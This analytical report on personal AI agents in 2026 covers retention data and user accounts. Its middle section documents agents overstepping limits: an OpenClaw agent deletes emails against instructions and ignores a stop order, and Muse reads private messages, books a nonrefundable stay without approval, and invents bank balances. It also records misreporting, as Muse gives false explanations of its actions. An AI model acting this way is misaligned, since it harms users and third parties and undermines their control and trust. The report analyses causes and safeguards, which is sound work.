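Retention figures avoid this problem by following people from the day they start. The table compares Sensor Tower's US estimates for Muse with an average for three chatbots and with much older figures for apps in general, which Griffith (2016) took from the marketing company Appboy.

| | Next day | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, 2026 | 73% | 30% | 23% |
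| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, average | Not given | 19% | 16% |
| Apps in general, 2016 | Under 25% | 11% | Not given |

Muse did well by these standards, but Moadel also reports Sensor Tower's finding that ChatGPT's retention overtakes Muse's between the eighth and ninth day, which seems to contradict the table. The two results are compatible if ChatGPT retains users much better than Claude and Grok. For example, if 14-day retention were 26% for ChatGPT, 12% for Claude and 10% for Grok, the average would be 16%, and ChatGPT would still be ahead of Muse. ChatGPT is the most useful comparison of the three for a product meant to become a daily habit, and Muse's retention stays above ChatGPT's for only about a week.

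The 2016 figures are old, and they average over all kinds of apps, including many that people need only once or twice. They are mainly a reminder that apps normally lose most new users within a week.

Time spent may also be a poor measure of how much people like an agent, although it usually works for chatbots. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a data brief from August, before Muse existed, reported that Americans spent about 22 minutes a day in ChatGPT and 9.5 minutes in Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. An agent that needs 20 minutes of correction would look more popular by this measure than one that takes a few seconds and one tap to get its user a refund.

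Zuckerberg said that Muse's early retention was more than twice that of Threads, Meta's rival to X. It is unclear whether he meant retention after a day, a week or a month, which makes the comparison less informative. Early figures can also be a poor guide to later success. In the same call, Zuckerberg said that Threads had passed X in monthly users, even though it kept a smaller share of its first users than Muse has.

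Zuckerberg also said that retention improved the longer early users had been using Muse. This would happen even if nobody became more attached to it. If 20 of 100 new users never leave and half of the others still using it leave each week, retention rises from 60% in the first week to about 67% in the second.

| Week | People still using it | Share of the previous week's users who stayed |
|---|---|---|
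| 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 60 | 60% |
| 2 | 40 | 67% |
| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 4 | 25 | 83% |

The last column rises every week only because the less interested people have already left. A personal agent could actually become more useful as it learns its user's preferences and gains access to more accounts. Meta's remark is consistent with both explanations and doesn't show which is right.

### What fast growth hides

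虎嗅网 reports that the number of Instinct users was growing by 10% to 11% a day around the end of September 2026. At that rate, most users would be new, so the figure is almost no evidence of how people feel after a month.

Suppose growth is a steady 10% a day and nobody leaves. The number of users $n$ days ago was then today's number divided by $1.1^n$, so the share of today's users who joined since then is

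$$1 - 1.1^{-n}$$

This is 49% for $n = 7$ and 94% for $n = 30$, so about half the users have had the agent for a week or less, and only 6% have had it for more than a month. If people leave, the share of newcomers is even larger, because fewer of the earlier users remain. Growth was probably slower at some point during the summer, which would make the older group larger, but any product growing this fast has mostly new users.

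Rapid growth can also hide a heavy loss of users. A product that gains 15% a day and loses 5% grows as fast as one that gains 10% and loses nobody. At a loss of 5% a day, only 21% of new users remain after 30 days. The company might not notice until it runs out of new people to attract. Instinct's growth also partly reflects how many invitations go out.

### People who link their accounts

Instinct's founder, Shinn, says in an interview published by 虎嗅网 that ordinary users typically take two to three weeks to give Instinct access to a bank card, their email or their full calendar. According to Shinn, about 80% of users stay for the long term once they have linked at least one of these and seen the benefit for themselves.

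People who link an account differ from other users in several ways, so linking may not be why they stay. They have already used Instinct for two or three weeks, which excludes anyone who lost interest in the first few days. They trust Instinct more than people who don't share their card details with it, and they probably have more errands to give it. Shinn's condition that they have also seen the benefit excludes still more of the people likely to leave.

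The delay before people link an account can by itself produce a large gap in retention, even if linking has no effect. Suppose 1,000 people join and 700 leave within three weeks. Of the 300 who remain, 150 then link an account and 150 never do. If linking makes no difference, and 80% of each group (120 people) is still there two months later, retention is 80% among those who linked. Among everyone who never linked, including the 700 who left early, it is 120 out of 850, or 14%.

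Medical researchers call this mistake immortal time bias. Patients who receive a treatment months after diagnosis must have survived until then, so the treatment can appear to save lives even if it has no effect. Researchers can avoid this by counting both groups from the same point in time. In the example, the gap disappears when we compare only the people who were still there after three weeks.

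Shinn's 80% also comes from a small group of early adopters, unless growth was much slower before September. If Instinct's user base grew by a steady 10% a day and nobody left, only 26% of users joined at least two weeks ago, and 14% at least three weeks ago. Someone who linked an account after two weeks and then stayed for another month must have joined at least 44 days ago, and only about 1.5% of users did.

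Linking an account may still help keep users. An agent that can read email has more chances to be useful, and setting everything up again with a competitor takes some effort. That effort would raise retention without making users any happier with the agent.

### What a good retention study would report

A useful retention report would show how many of the people who signed up in a particular week, including those who never connected anything, were still using the agent after one, seven, 30, 90 and 180 days. Even Muse's first public users won't reach 90 days until December 7, and dots and Duet are newer. Six-month figures would be more useful for judging whether people keep using these products after the novelty effect fades. The novelty effect is the extra use and goodwill a product gets because it is new.

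The study would separate the different things that companies call use:

- sending the agent a request
- answering or approving something it suggested
- reading its messages without replying
- having tasks run in the background with no response from the user at all

It would also report how many people kept using the agent but muted it, disconnected an account or narrowed a permission. Someone who withdrew access to her email after a bad mistake would count the same in an ordinary retention figure as someone who gave the agent her bank card. It would give separate figures for people who came through an advertisement and people invited by a friend, since a change in the mix could change retention even if the product stayed the same.

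The same study should also measure approval. If the approval rate rises over six months, researchers could check whether users catch a larger or smaller share of planted requests. They would need to include people who stopped using the agent, because those who regretted an approval may be among the first to leave.

An experiment could show whether linking accounts makes people more likely to keep using the agent. The company would encourage a random half of its new users to connect their email in the first week and give the other half no such prompt for a month. Researchers would compare continued use among everyone in the two groups, including people who ignored the prompt.

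Suppose that after four weeks, 400 of 1,000 people in the first group have linked their email and 330 are still using the agent, compared with 100 and 300 in the second. The prompt led 300 more people to link their email and 30 more to keep using the agent. If the prompt affected retention only by getting people to link, about one in ten of those who linked because of the prompt stayed because they had linked.

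## What has gone wrong in use

An agent that can read and change someone's email is more useful than one that can't, but it can also do more damage. The best-documented failures of 2026 involve OpenClaw and Muse. Their causes differ, so a safeguard that would have prevented one would often not have prevented another.

### Two hundred emails

An OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, after she had told it to wait. On February 23, she described the incident on X. She had told the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox where little was at stake. She then connected it to her larger main inbox, and it started deleting emails without asking.

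Yue ordered the agent to stop from her phone, but it kept going. OpenClaw was running on her Mac mini, and she wrote, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise offers little protection, because even if the harness saved it as a note, the agent could lose or ignore the note like any other instruction.

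News reports disagree about what Yue lost. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* says the agent deleted files from her Mac, while Gizmodo says it deleted her entire inbox. Yue's post mentions only the inbox, and her phrase "speedrun deleting your inbox" describes the deletion in progress, not the final result. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says the agent deleted and archived hundreds. The best estimate is therefore a few hundred emails, some of them only archived.

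It is unclear whether she recovered the deleted emails or OpenClaw's developers replied to her. Most email services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a few weeks, so much of the damage was probably reversible.

The cause seems to have been compaction, which shortens earlier text in a long session. Lambert warns that this can lose an instruction. LatestLY reports that the agent failed during compaction on a large inbox, and Dataconomy reports that compaction removed Yue's safety instruction.

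This risk grows with the length of the task. If each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving an instruction, the chance that the instruction survives $k$ compactions is $0.95^k$, or about 60% after ten. A small test inbox may never need compaction, so Yue could learn little from weeks of success there about how the agent would handle a large one.

### Messages that Muse wasn't supposed to see

In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse sent him an unprompted notification. Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column, offered to do the research and flagged a message from his editor about a column due on Monday. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes his account. He says he never gave Muse permission to read his messages and remembers explicitly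 refusing access.

Over the following week, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) accused Muse of uploading people's messages to Meta's cloud, and Linternaute's *187 000 messages en une journée* (2026) put the number at 187,000 in a day. Meta's vice president of communications, Andy Stone, said the company didn't believe that Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent.

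Manton Reece, who develops Mac software, tested whether Muse could have read texts on a Mac without permission. Reece (2026) explains in *Muse privacy and trust* that the Messages app keeps its texts in a database on the Mac. He added code to his own app to read that database, but the operating system blocked it, as it does unless the user has granted a permission called Full Disk Access. He then tried to go through another app that already had this permission, which brought up a confirmation prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably couldn't have read the database without permission, though he conceded that it is very hard to reconstruct afterwards what went wrong.

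In a second case, Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). She wrote to colleagues that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". One replied that Muse had default permission to read notifications on his Android phone.

Reuters then reproduced the access with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone through its notification permission, and on a Mac through Apple's accessibility features and screenshots. The same requests failed on an iPhone. *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that none of this broke Signal's encryption,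 because a message has to appear as readable text on the recipient's device.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Meta says users have to opt in to notification access on Android, and on a Mac they have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. This contradicts the account of the employee who found notification access switched on by default. Both accounts could be accurate if he had a different version, since Meta also says employees test versions of Muse that the public doesn't get.

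The Mac result matters for Aten's case because Reece had tested only the database. If Aten had allowed screen recording for some other purpose, Muse could have read his conversation on the screen. That would explain the notification, but hardly the 187,000 messages, which is more than two a second for 24 hours. That total, if correct, suggests that Muse copied the database, which would have required Aten to grant Full Disk Access at some point. Either way, the most likely explanation is that he had granted more access than he realized, since the names "Accessibility" and "Full Disk Access" don't make it clear that these permissions can let an app read private messages.

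Aten and the employee both discovered the access because Muse wrote to them about what it had read. A reactive chatbot with the same access might have given no sign of it for months. The two users could withdraw the permission, but Muse had already read the material, and the editor, the co-host and the sister never had a say in that.

Muse also gave Aten a false explanation. When he asked how it knew about the conversation, it said it had read his notifications. Reece thinks Muse clearly made this up. TechRadar calls it a lie, but it was only a lie if the model knew the real source, and it may not have. The harness may have given the model the text of the conversation without any record of where it came from, in which case the model would have made up a plausible source when asked.

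### Strangers' bank balances, or invented ones

Reuters found the Signal complaint among more than two dozen posts that Meta employees had written for colleagues while testing Muse. Another post came from a man who used Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing. In early November, Muse added "BTW, two bank updates" to its usual chat and gave balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never told Muse about a bank account and feared it was sending him someone else's information.

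Other employees got messages about product orders they hadn't placed, career advice they hadn't sought and a childcare request they hadn't made. One saw Muse offer to message the seller of a coffee table in a conversation the employee described as "not my conversation". Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026) had reported at the launch, before these posts, that people inside Meta were worried about how Muse managed its access to sensitive data.

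A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to be making up messages in response. These messages tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. Some people got updates on Bitcoin they may not have owned.

Under Horvitz's rule, an agent with nothing useful to tell the user should stay silent, because the chance that she wants a message is close to zero. These prompts push for a message anyway, so the model has to find a subject, and it can invent one. Meta also has a commercial reason to want such messages, because they bring people back to the app.

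If the balances were invented, they were a nuisance, and harmful to anyone who relied on them to pay a bill, but real balances would mean that Muse was leaking customers' finances to strangers. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Constantin says that Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was inventing the data or exposing it. Meta says that many of the messages were hallucinations and that it has fixed the problem.

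Engineers at Meta could check where the $2,722.58 came from by looking at the text the model received just before it wrote the message. If the figure appears there, Muse leaked or misplaced a real number, and if it doesn't, the model most likely made it up. Neither the employee nor any other user could tell which had happened from their phone.

### A stay that couldn't be refunded

The most expensive mistake in the posts may be a nonrefundable Airbnb stay that an employee said Muse booked without permission. Meta said of the examples in general that they were isolated incidents and that employee testing exists to find such problems. It is unclear whether either Meta or the host returned the money.

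This case is harder to explain than the others because Muse is supposed to ask before it buys anything. The employee may have wanted a list of places to stay, while Muse took the request as an order to book one. That would resemble the students' experience with OpenClaw, which sent an email they had asked for but expected to see first. An earlier permission may instead have covered the booking, since Axios reports that Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorized them. Or the approval check may have failed in a test version. The record of any approval request and the employee's answer would show which of these happened.

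Robb's keyboard sale raises a similar problem of authority. When Muse accepted a lower price, it may have misunderstood what "handling" buyers' messages included. But its claim that Robb was home was false, and an apology could not undo the wasted trip the buyer's family made.

Sometimes a person makes the mistake rather than the software. *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Meta had tested sending some Muse tasks to a "human concierge" who makes phone calls, and that one of these contractors reportedly "got racist". Controls on the model don't restrain the contractors. A user who is comfortable with software reading her medical appointments may still object to a contractor reading them.

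### Causes and safeguards

The table sorts these cases by their most likely cause. Aten's case appears twice because Muse probably had wider access than he realized and then described that access incorrectly.

| Cause | Case | What would have helped | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction lost over a long task | Yue's emails | Code that blocks deletion until she approves | A firmer instruction in the chat |
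| Access wider than the user realized | The Signal reminder; probably Aten's texts | Notification and screen access that stays off until the user turns it on for a named app | Encryption; disconnecting Gmail |
| False report by the agent | Muse's explanation to Aten; its message to Robb's buyer | For Aten, a log that ordinary code writes; for the buyer, Robb's approval of each reply | Asking the agent to explain itself |
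| Fault in the product | The bank balances, if Muse invented them | No pressure to send messages; a source for every figure | Approval of purchases; narrower permissions |
| Misunderstood request | Possibly the Airbnb stay and the lower price for Robb's keyboard | An approval request that shows the price and terms | An audit trail, which records the mistake only afterwards |
| Hostile text in a message | None of these | | |

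If OpenClaw had asked Yue about each email separately, she would have had more than 200 requests to answer and would probably have stopped reading them. A single list of proposed deletions, which is what she had asked for, would have been much easier to check. Even if the approval check had failed, a cap of, for example, ten deletions an hour would have given her time to reach the Mac mini and stop the agent before it deleted many emails.

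She also needed a stop command that didn't depend on the model, which may not read a message until it has finished a batch of work. A stop button in the harness would end the loop whatever the model was doing.

The most effective safeguards for private messages may be those built into the phone or the messaging app. Signal lets users hide message text from notifications, which would have blocked the Android route but not the Mac one. Apple has since restricted the accessibility route and added permissions meant for agents, according to Bot Mutiny. Sentinel, Meta's separate checking program, enforces the permissions it is given, so it presumably wouldn't have blocked access that the user's settings allowed.

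Invented bank balances are the clearest example of a failure that permissions can't prevent, because a model can make up a balance without access to a bank. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase won't allow agents to access customers' accounts and act for them, which should stop an agent from moving money there but not from inventing a balance. A better defense is for the harness to check any figure against the connected account and show the source beside it, such as "Capital One, read at 9:14 a.m." If it finds no source, it shouldn't send the message.

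None of these cases involves prompt injection, the attack that much of the security work on agents aims to prevent. The defenses may be working, but a successful attack would also be the hardest kind of failure to notice. Yue could watch her emails disappear, but if someone used a hidden instruction to steal the traveler's passport scan, the thief would want to hide it and the agent might not mention it.

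### What incident reports cannot show

None of these cases shows how often agents fail, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents complete. If 500 Meta employees each gave Muse 20 tasks a week for the ten weeks between its launch and the Reuters investigation, it received 100,000 tasks, and 25 posts would mean one reported failure per 4,000 tasks. With 5,000 employees, it would be one per 40,000. But if people posted about only one failure in 20, the true rates would be one per 200 and one per 2,000. All of these assumptions are plausible, and the highest rate is 200 times the lowest.

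Meta's phrase "isolated incidents" could therefore be fair or badly misleading. With this many users, even a low failure rate would produce many failures. If 2.5 million people each gave Muse two tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 went seriously wrong, there would be 500 serious failures every day.

Dramatic failures also spread much further than dull ones. Fortune (2026) wrote that for one day in February, Yue was the most talked-about person at Meta. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* reconstructs the case from nine public sources, all of them about one inbox. The story spread partly because Yue is an alignment researcher. An accountant who lost control of an agent would attract less attention, but would probably have more trouble stopping it.

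User reports are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to which problems are most common. Quiet mistakes, such as archiving one important email among a hundred newsletters or missing a cheaper flight, may never be reported. Suppose agents make 100 mistakes, ten dramatic and 90 quiet. If users report five of the dramatic ones and one of the quiet ones, dramatic mistakes make up five of the six reports but only a tenth of all mistakes.

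The people reporting problems also differ from ordinary users. Meta's employees know more about AI than most customers, so they may be quicker to notice that something is wrong, and they have colleagues to ask. They were also using versions of Muse different from the public one, so some of their problems may never have reached customers. First-hand accounts also depend on memory. Aten may be right that he refused access, but a dated record of every permission he granted would be much better evidence.

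The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on Yue, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the event qualifies as an incident. Researchers can use the monitor to find cases and compare their causes, but they can't calculate a failure rate from it because it doesn't record the tasks that went well. No failure rate appears to be public for any of the personal agents discussed here. The closest substitutes come from controlled tests, where researchers know how many tasks they set.

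With users' consent, a company could measure the rate of serious mistakes by having independent reviewers check the logs of randomly chosen finished tasks against what the users wanted. If they found six serious mistakes in 3,000 tasks, the estimate would be one in 500, including mistakes users hadn't noticed. It would leave out times when the agent should have acted but didn't, such as when it ignored an airline's cancellation email. To find those, reviewers would have to sample whole days of a user's email and calendar, which few users are likely to allow.

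## What people report after weeks of use

Few people would let a reviewer read a day of their email, but some have written publicly about their weeks with an agent. These accounts can explain why a particular person kept an agent or took away some of its permissions, which usage records rarely do, but they can't show how often agents fail or how many people keep using them.

### A month with Instinct

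Sanuj Bhatia, who writes for the tech site Android Authority, had long avoided agents because he was tired of all the AI already in his life. He signed up for one, Instinct, in September 2026. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) says he connected Instinct to WhatsApp and messaged it as he would a friend. He was planning his wedding on top of his job, and he wasn't keeping up with his email.

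He asked Instinct to watch flight prices and tell him when they dropped. It also contacted airlines to claim points missing from his earlier flights, dealt with customer support, collected insurance quotes and drew up a shortlist of hotels and Airbnbs for his bachelor trip. He wanted an interactive wedding invitation that would open in a web browser, but none of the vendors he approached could make one within his budget, so he made it with Instinct's help. Some of these jobs were fairly complicated, and he was surprised by how well Instinct handled most of them.

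After he connected his Gmail account, Instinct sent him a digest every morning with the important emails and whatever he needed to do before work. One digest covered an insurance renewal, bill due dates and a shipment. He could also answer email from WhatsApp. Instinct used emojis and reacted to his messages, and at times he almost forgot he wasn't texting a person.

Gmail also made him the most uneasy. Bhatia values his privacy but had let an agent read some of his most personal information because he wasn't getting to important emails without it. He became more worried when he learned that disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete what Instinct has already stored. According to the reports he cites, users have to request deletion through Instinct's dashboard.

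Then Instinct sent an email before Bhatia had explicitly approved the final version. He was using Instinct to draft a reply to a company's PR representative and was still working out what he wanted to say. Nothing bad came of it, but he realized how easily something could have. He has since told Instinct to always ask for his permission.

It is unclear why Instinct sent the email. It may have mistaken a comment on the draft for approval, since "that's better" and "send it" are both ordinary chat messages and the model has to work out which one the user meant. If so, the new instruction may not help much, because Instinct could ask for permission and then misread the answer. A separate send button would remove the ambiguity. An agent can also lose an instruction in the chat more easily than a rule in the harness, as Yue found with her inbox.

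The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an August entry in its public monitor, covers complaints similar to Bhatia's from other users in Instinct's private testing in San Francisco. The OECD classed the case as a hazard instead of an incident because nobody had confirmed any harm. Bhatia's email would presumably count as a hazard too.

### One week with Muse, and six weeks later

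Stephen Radochia, also of Android Authority, wrote about Muse twice. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) describes giving it three jobs. Every couple of hours, it collected news stories on subjects he likes. Twice a day, it searched eBay for vintage electronics. It also went through his Gmail for offers of products to review, and found an important one he had missed.

Muse's first list of eBay items included some in poor condition and others that didn't match what Radochia wanted. He told it to include only items in excellent condition or new in their boxes, sort them by date and show only those he could buy immediately. After that, it worked perfectly, and the results of a search that used to take him 30 minutes in the evening were ready when he finished work. Someone less patient or less familiar with eBay might have given up after the first list.

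By mid-November, Radochia was still using Muse for eBay and email. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* (Radochia, 2026), he adds that Muse had planned a drive to Florida, with stops and hotels within his budget. But he booked the hotels himself from links Muse sent him, because he didn't yet trust it to complete the bookings. After the first week, he had been unsure about letting an AI make purchases, and he still felt that way about six weeks later.

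Pawel Jozefiak's *I Trust My Car More Than My AI Agent* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this well. Jozefiak, who built an agent that works for him every day, thinks that "trust is repetition plus outcomes you can predict". He trusts his car because he has driven it about 100,000 kilometers. In six weeks, Radochia could have seen Muse search eBay 84 times, but he had seen it plan only one long drive. If trust depends on repetition, people will soon trust an agent with daily searches but may take years to trust it with holidays.

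Radochia also gave a dot the same eBay and email tasks, and it did them just as well. He found the dot more versatile because it had context on his other projects in ChatGPT, but he chose Muse "for now". Muse was free, and he had never used more than half his weekly allowance, while a dot then required a $100-a-month subscription. He says the price "absolutely skews" his view. Now that the $20 plan includes dots, he might choose differently, so his choice is better evidence about price than about which agent people prefer.

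### Shorter trials

For *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent* (Tan, 2026), Eli Tan of the New York Times used Muse nonstop for two weeks and connected it to his email and bank accounts. Muse ordered his groceries, scheduled meetings and set his fantasy football lineups. He was particularly surprised when it phoned his dental insurer, gave his member ID, answered a security question and waited on hold. Ten minutes after starting, it called Tan and put him through to a representative. He concluded that Muse was the most useful AI app he had ever used.

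TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* is another favorable account. Lance Ulanoff was a little nervous about letting Muse look through his inbox on his first day, but it found an important message he had missed. It drafted a reply, which they edited together before Muse sent it. Nearly the same task went wrong for Bhatia, but Ulanoff had a chance to finish the reply.

Siegler (2026) was won over even sooner. In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, written about a week after the launch, he calls Muse the first Meta product he has really liked in years, though he asks in the subtitle whether Meta can keep people using it. He named his agent Moneypenny, after the James Bond secretary, and praised a tab of suggested tasks that Meta keeps updating, apparently using what it knows about the user. By late October, he was using both Muse and dots, and wrote that messages from one or the other amazed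 him every day.

Jonathan Bell of the design magazine Wallpaper was much less enthusiastic after using Muse for a couple of weeks. In *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, Bell (2026) complains that Muse is no use at all until the user gives it a lot of access. He also describes an agent that intrudes on conversations, defers too much to its user and will "happily create busywork around hitherto non-existent tasks". Bell presents these faults as the general consensus about Muse, so it is unclear how many he experienced himself.

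### Do most people need one?

Taylor Otwell, who created the web framework Laravel, argues that most people's lives aren't complex enough to need such an agent. Another user reported running out of uses for one within an hour. If they are right, better software won't solve the problem, because users have nothing for the agent to do.

Most of the favorable accounts come from people with unusually busy lives, so they don't refute Otwell. Bhatia was about to get married, and Radochia gets a lot of PR email every day. Megan Roszak is an executive coach who founded a business and has 11-year-old twins. Megan Cerullo interviewed her in November for CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*. Siegler himself concedes that most people have no idea what to do with these products.

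He replies that the benefit comes from the tedious tasks people put off. Roszak's agent, Fo, made an appointment with her electric company, which saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. It also handled returns to the online marketplaces Poshmark and Etsy, and she got $250 back. She would have made the appointment anyway, but she used to let returns like these drop, so without Fo she would probably have lost the $250.

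Most people, not only busy ones, have a few chores like this, though perhaps not enough to need an agent every day. Priyanka Desai, who writes a newsletter and co-hosts a podcast, used to put off doctor's appointments and haircuts, and didn't want to spend time on the phone asking Delta for a rebate when a flight's Wi-Fi failed. In *My AI agent is making me lamer* (Desai, 2026), she reports that after a few months with personal agents, her inbox is nearly always empty and she no longer neglects such things.

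Siegler argues that even five minutes saved per task adds up, but the total depends on the number of tasks. Suppose an agent sends six messages a day and each takes 15 seconds to read, which comes to about 10 minutes a week. Someone who hands over 20 errands a week saves 100 minutes and hardly notices the messages. Someone who hands over three saves 15 minutes and spends two-thirds of that reading. Messages that a busy person finds helpful could therefore make the agent almost worthless to someone with few errands, unless some of the messages save money or prevent a missed deadline.

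### What to expect after three months

If either view is right, people will use their agents less after the first few weeks. Many of the errands they had put off built up over months or years. Bhatia's missing airline points, for example, came from past flights. Once an agent has cleared that backlog, it has only new errands to do.

Suppose a person has 40 postponed errands and gets two new ones each week. An agent that completes ten a week clears the backlog in five weeks. After that, it completes only two a week, 80% fewer than before, even if the user is happy with it. With no new errands, the work runs out after four weeks.

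| Week | Errands done for someone with two new ones a week | Errands done for someone with no new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 0 |

The two people look the same for a month, so a month-long trial can't settle the argument. If Otwell is right, after three months most users will be like the person with no new errands, and those who remain will mainly be people with businesses, large families or a lot of travel. If Siegler is right, many ordinary users will still hand over a few errands a week, partly because the agent finds some of them without being asked. A user who ran out of ideas in an hour might therefore have found more uses if the agent had made suggestions.

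Early enthusiasm is a poor guide to which of these will happen. Desai quotes Sheel Mohnot, who sent Instinct 677 messages in five days, or about 135 a day. Instinct found him a podiatrist covered by his insurance and got his Comcast bill reduced. Hardly anyone could keep up that pace, so if he sent far fewer messages in November, it wouldn't mean he had lost interest. A better test would be whether Bhatia still gives Instinct new jobs after his wedding, when he no longer has invitations to send or a bachelor trip to plan.

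An agent that has finished its tasks may also look for more, which would explain Bell's complaint about busywork. Muse's built-in prompts to contact users between sessions would make this more likely.

### Where the saved time went

Desai expected to spend the time she saved on things she loves, such as browsing art, reading magazines and finding interesting people online. Instead, she was watching television at 10 p.m. and asking her agent about discounts. "The optimizing just became the new thing I do at night", she writes. She says she is more organized than ever but has also never felt less interesting.

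Desai also credits the agents with finding better things to do with her husband and friends than she would have suggested. She still thinks that a lot of what looked like wasted time was how she developed her taste and met people. Wheeler and colleagues similarly found that people want less automation where they expect to lose some fulfillment. But Desai noticed her loss only after months of delegating chores she had never enjoyed.

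Radochia had a similar but milder experience. Muse saves him half an hour of searching on eBay each evening, which gives him more time to look through what it found. He has spent a few dollars on its recommendations and isn't sure whether that's a good thing. An agent can speed up a task and still increase the time and money its user spends on that activity.

### Which patterns hold up

| Pattern | Accounts that bear on it | Support |
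|---|---|---|
| An early success wins the user over | Tan, TechRadar, Radochia | Good for people who stayed; unknown for those who left |
| Small, repeated tasks keep the agent in use | Bhatia, Radochia, Neely, Siegler, Desai | Good |
| Users gradually give the agent more access | Jozefiak for; TechRadar and Radochia mostly against | Thin |
| Needless messages irritate people into leaving | Bell for the irritation; no account of leaving | Thin |
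| People withdraw after a breach | Bhatia added a rule and stayed | Thin |

The evidence is strongest for repeated tasks because people with different agents and different lives describe them independently. Bhatia has his morning digest and Radochia his eBay search. Neely, who advises companies on technology in Sydney, gets a global news brief each morning and warnings about disruptions to his commute. He had tried many other assistants, and Instinct was the first to become part of his daily life, though he doesn't say how long he had used it. These tasks are unimpressive, but they keep going because the user sets them up once and doesn't have to think of them again.

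Nearly as many accounts describe an early success, and several of the successes were alike. For both Ulanoff and Radochia, Muse found an important email they had missed. This would plausibly persuade people, because it shows them that the agent corrected their own mistake. But people who dropped an agent may have had early successes too, and without their accounts we can't tell whether a good first task makes people stay.

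Giving an agent more access gradually fits Jozefiak's view of trust and the claim by Instinct's founder that people take two to three weeks to link an important account. The reviewers seem instead to have given a lot of access at the start and then gone no further. Ulanoff opened his inbox to the agent on the first day and Tan connected his bank within two weeks, but Radochia went about six weeks without letting Muse complete a booking. They may have hurried at first because they had an article to write.

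Needless messages annoy people, including Meta's own employees, who were annoyed when Muse sent them updates about unfamiliar bank accounts. It is less certain that the annoyance makes people leave, because they can often reduce the messages instead. Radochia, for example, sets how often Muse scans and contacts him so that it doesn't spam him with alerts. A user who never finds that setting may be more likely to delete the app.

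Siegler warns that a single breach of trust could be "game over" for a service. Bhatia, however, kept using Instinct after it made a mistake that alarmed him. He depended on it for his email and the mistake had done no harm, so he tightened its limits. People may react more strongly to a leaked medical record than to an early email to a PR representative. Jozefiak also kept an agent he didn't fully trust, and he now keeps track of what might break while it is running.

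### Who writes these accounts

Reviewers know more about technology than most people, enjoy trying new products, and get paid to do so. Radochia carefully corrected the eBay search as part of his job, but a typical user with the same trouble wouldn't be paid to keep trying. Reviewers also tend to have the crowded inboxes that agents are good at sorting, and they often write before the novelty has faded.

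Money may affect the accounts in less obvious ways. Android Authority, TechRadar and Wallpaper can earn commissions when readers buy through their links, although this doesn't mean a company paid for any of these reviews. Siegler is an investor who also writes about the industry. Neely has no affiliation with Instinct, but his post includes a link that lets readers join. But reviewers also have some reason to look for faults, because uncritical praise is dull to read.

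The larger problem is that people who quit early are mostly missing from these accounts. Someone who deletes an agent on the second day seldom has enough to say for an article, and detailed accounts from people who quit are hard to find even in November and December. The closest example is the person who ran out of uses in an hour, but people may also leave because of the price, a privacy scare or too many notifications, or forget that they have the agent.

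A diary study could include people who stop using the agent, by having them keep filling in the diary long enough to explain why. Researchers would recruit people before they got an agent and ask them each week what they had handed over, which messages were useless and which permissions they had changed. No such study of proactive personal agents appears to have been published yet. Wheeler and colleagues call for research that follows people over time to see whether they keep the same limits after an agent succeeds or fails. The experiment by Oh and colleagues used a simulated week, so it can't show this.

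The record of older voice assistants is a reason to be cautious about enthusiasm in the first few weeks. Siegler describes the history of personal assistants as a graveyard, but thinks this generation will survive because language models can now do the work. However, he thinks the "blank page" problem is harder for agents that can attempt almost anything than it was for Alexa and Siri.
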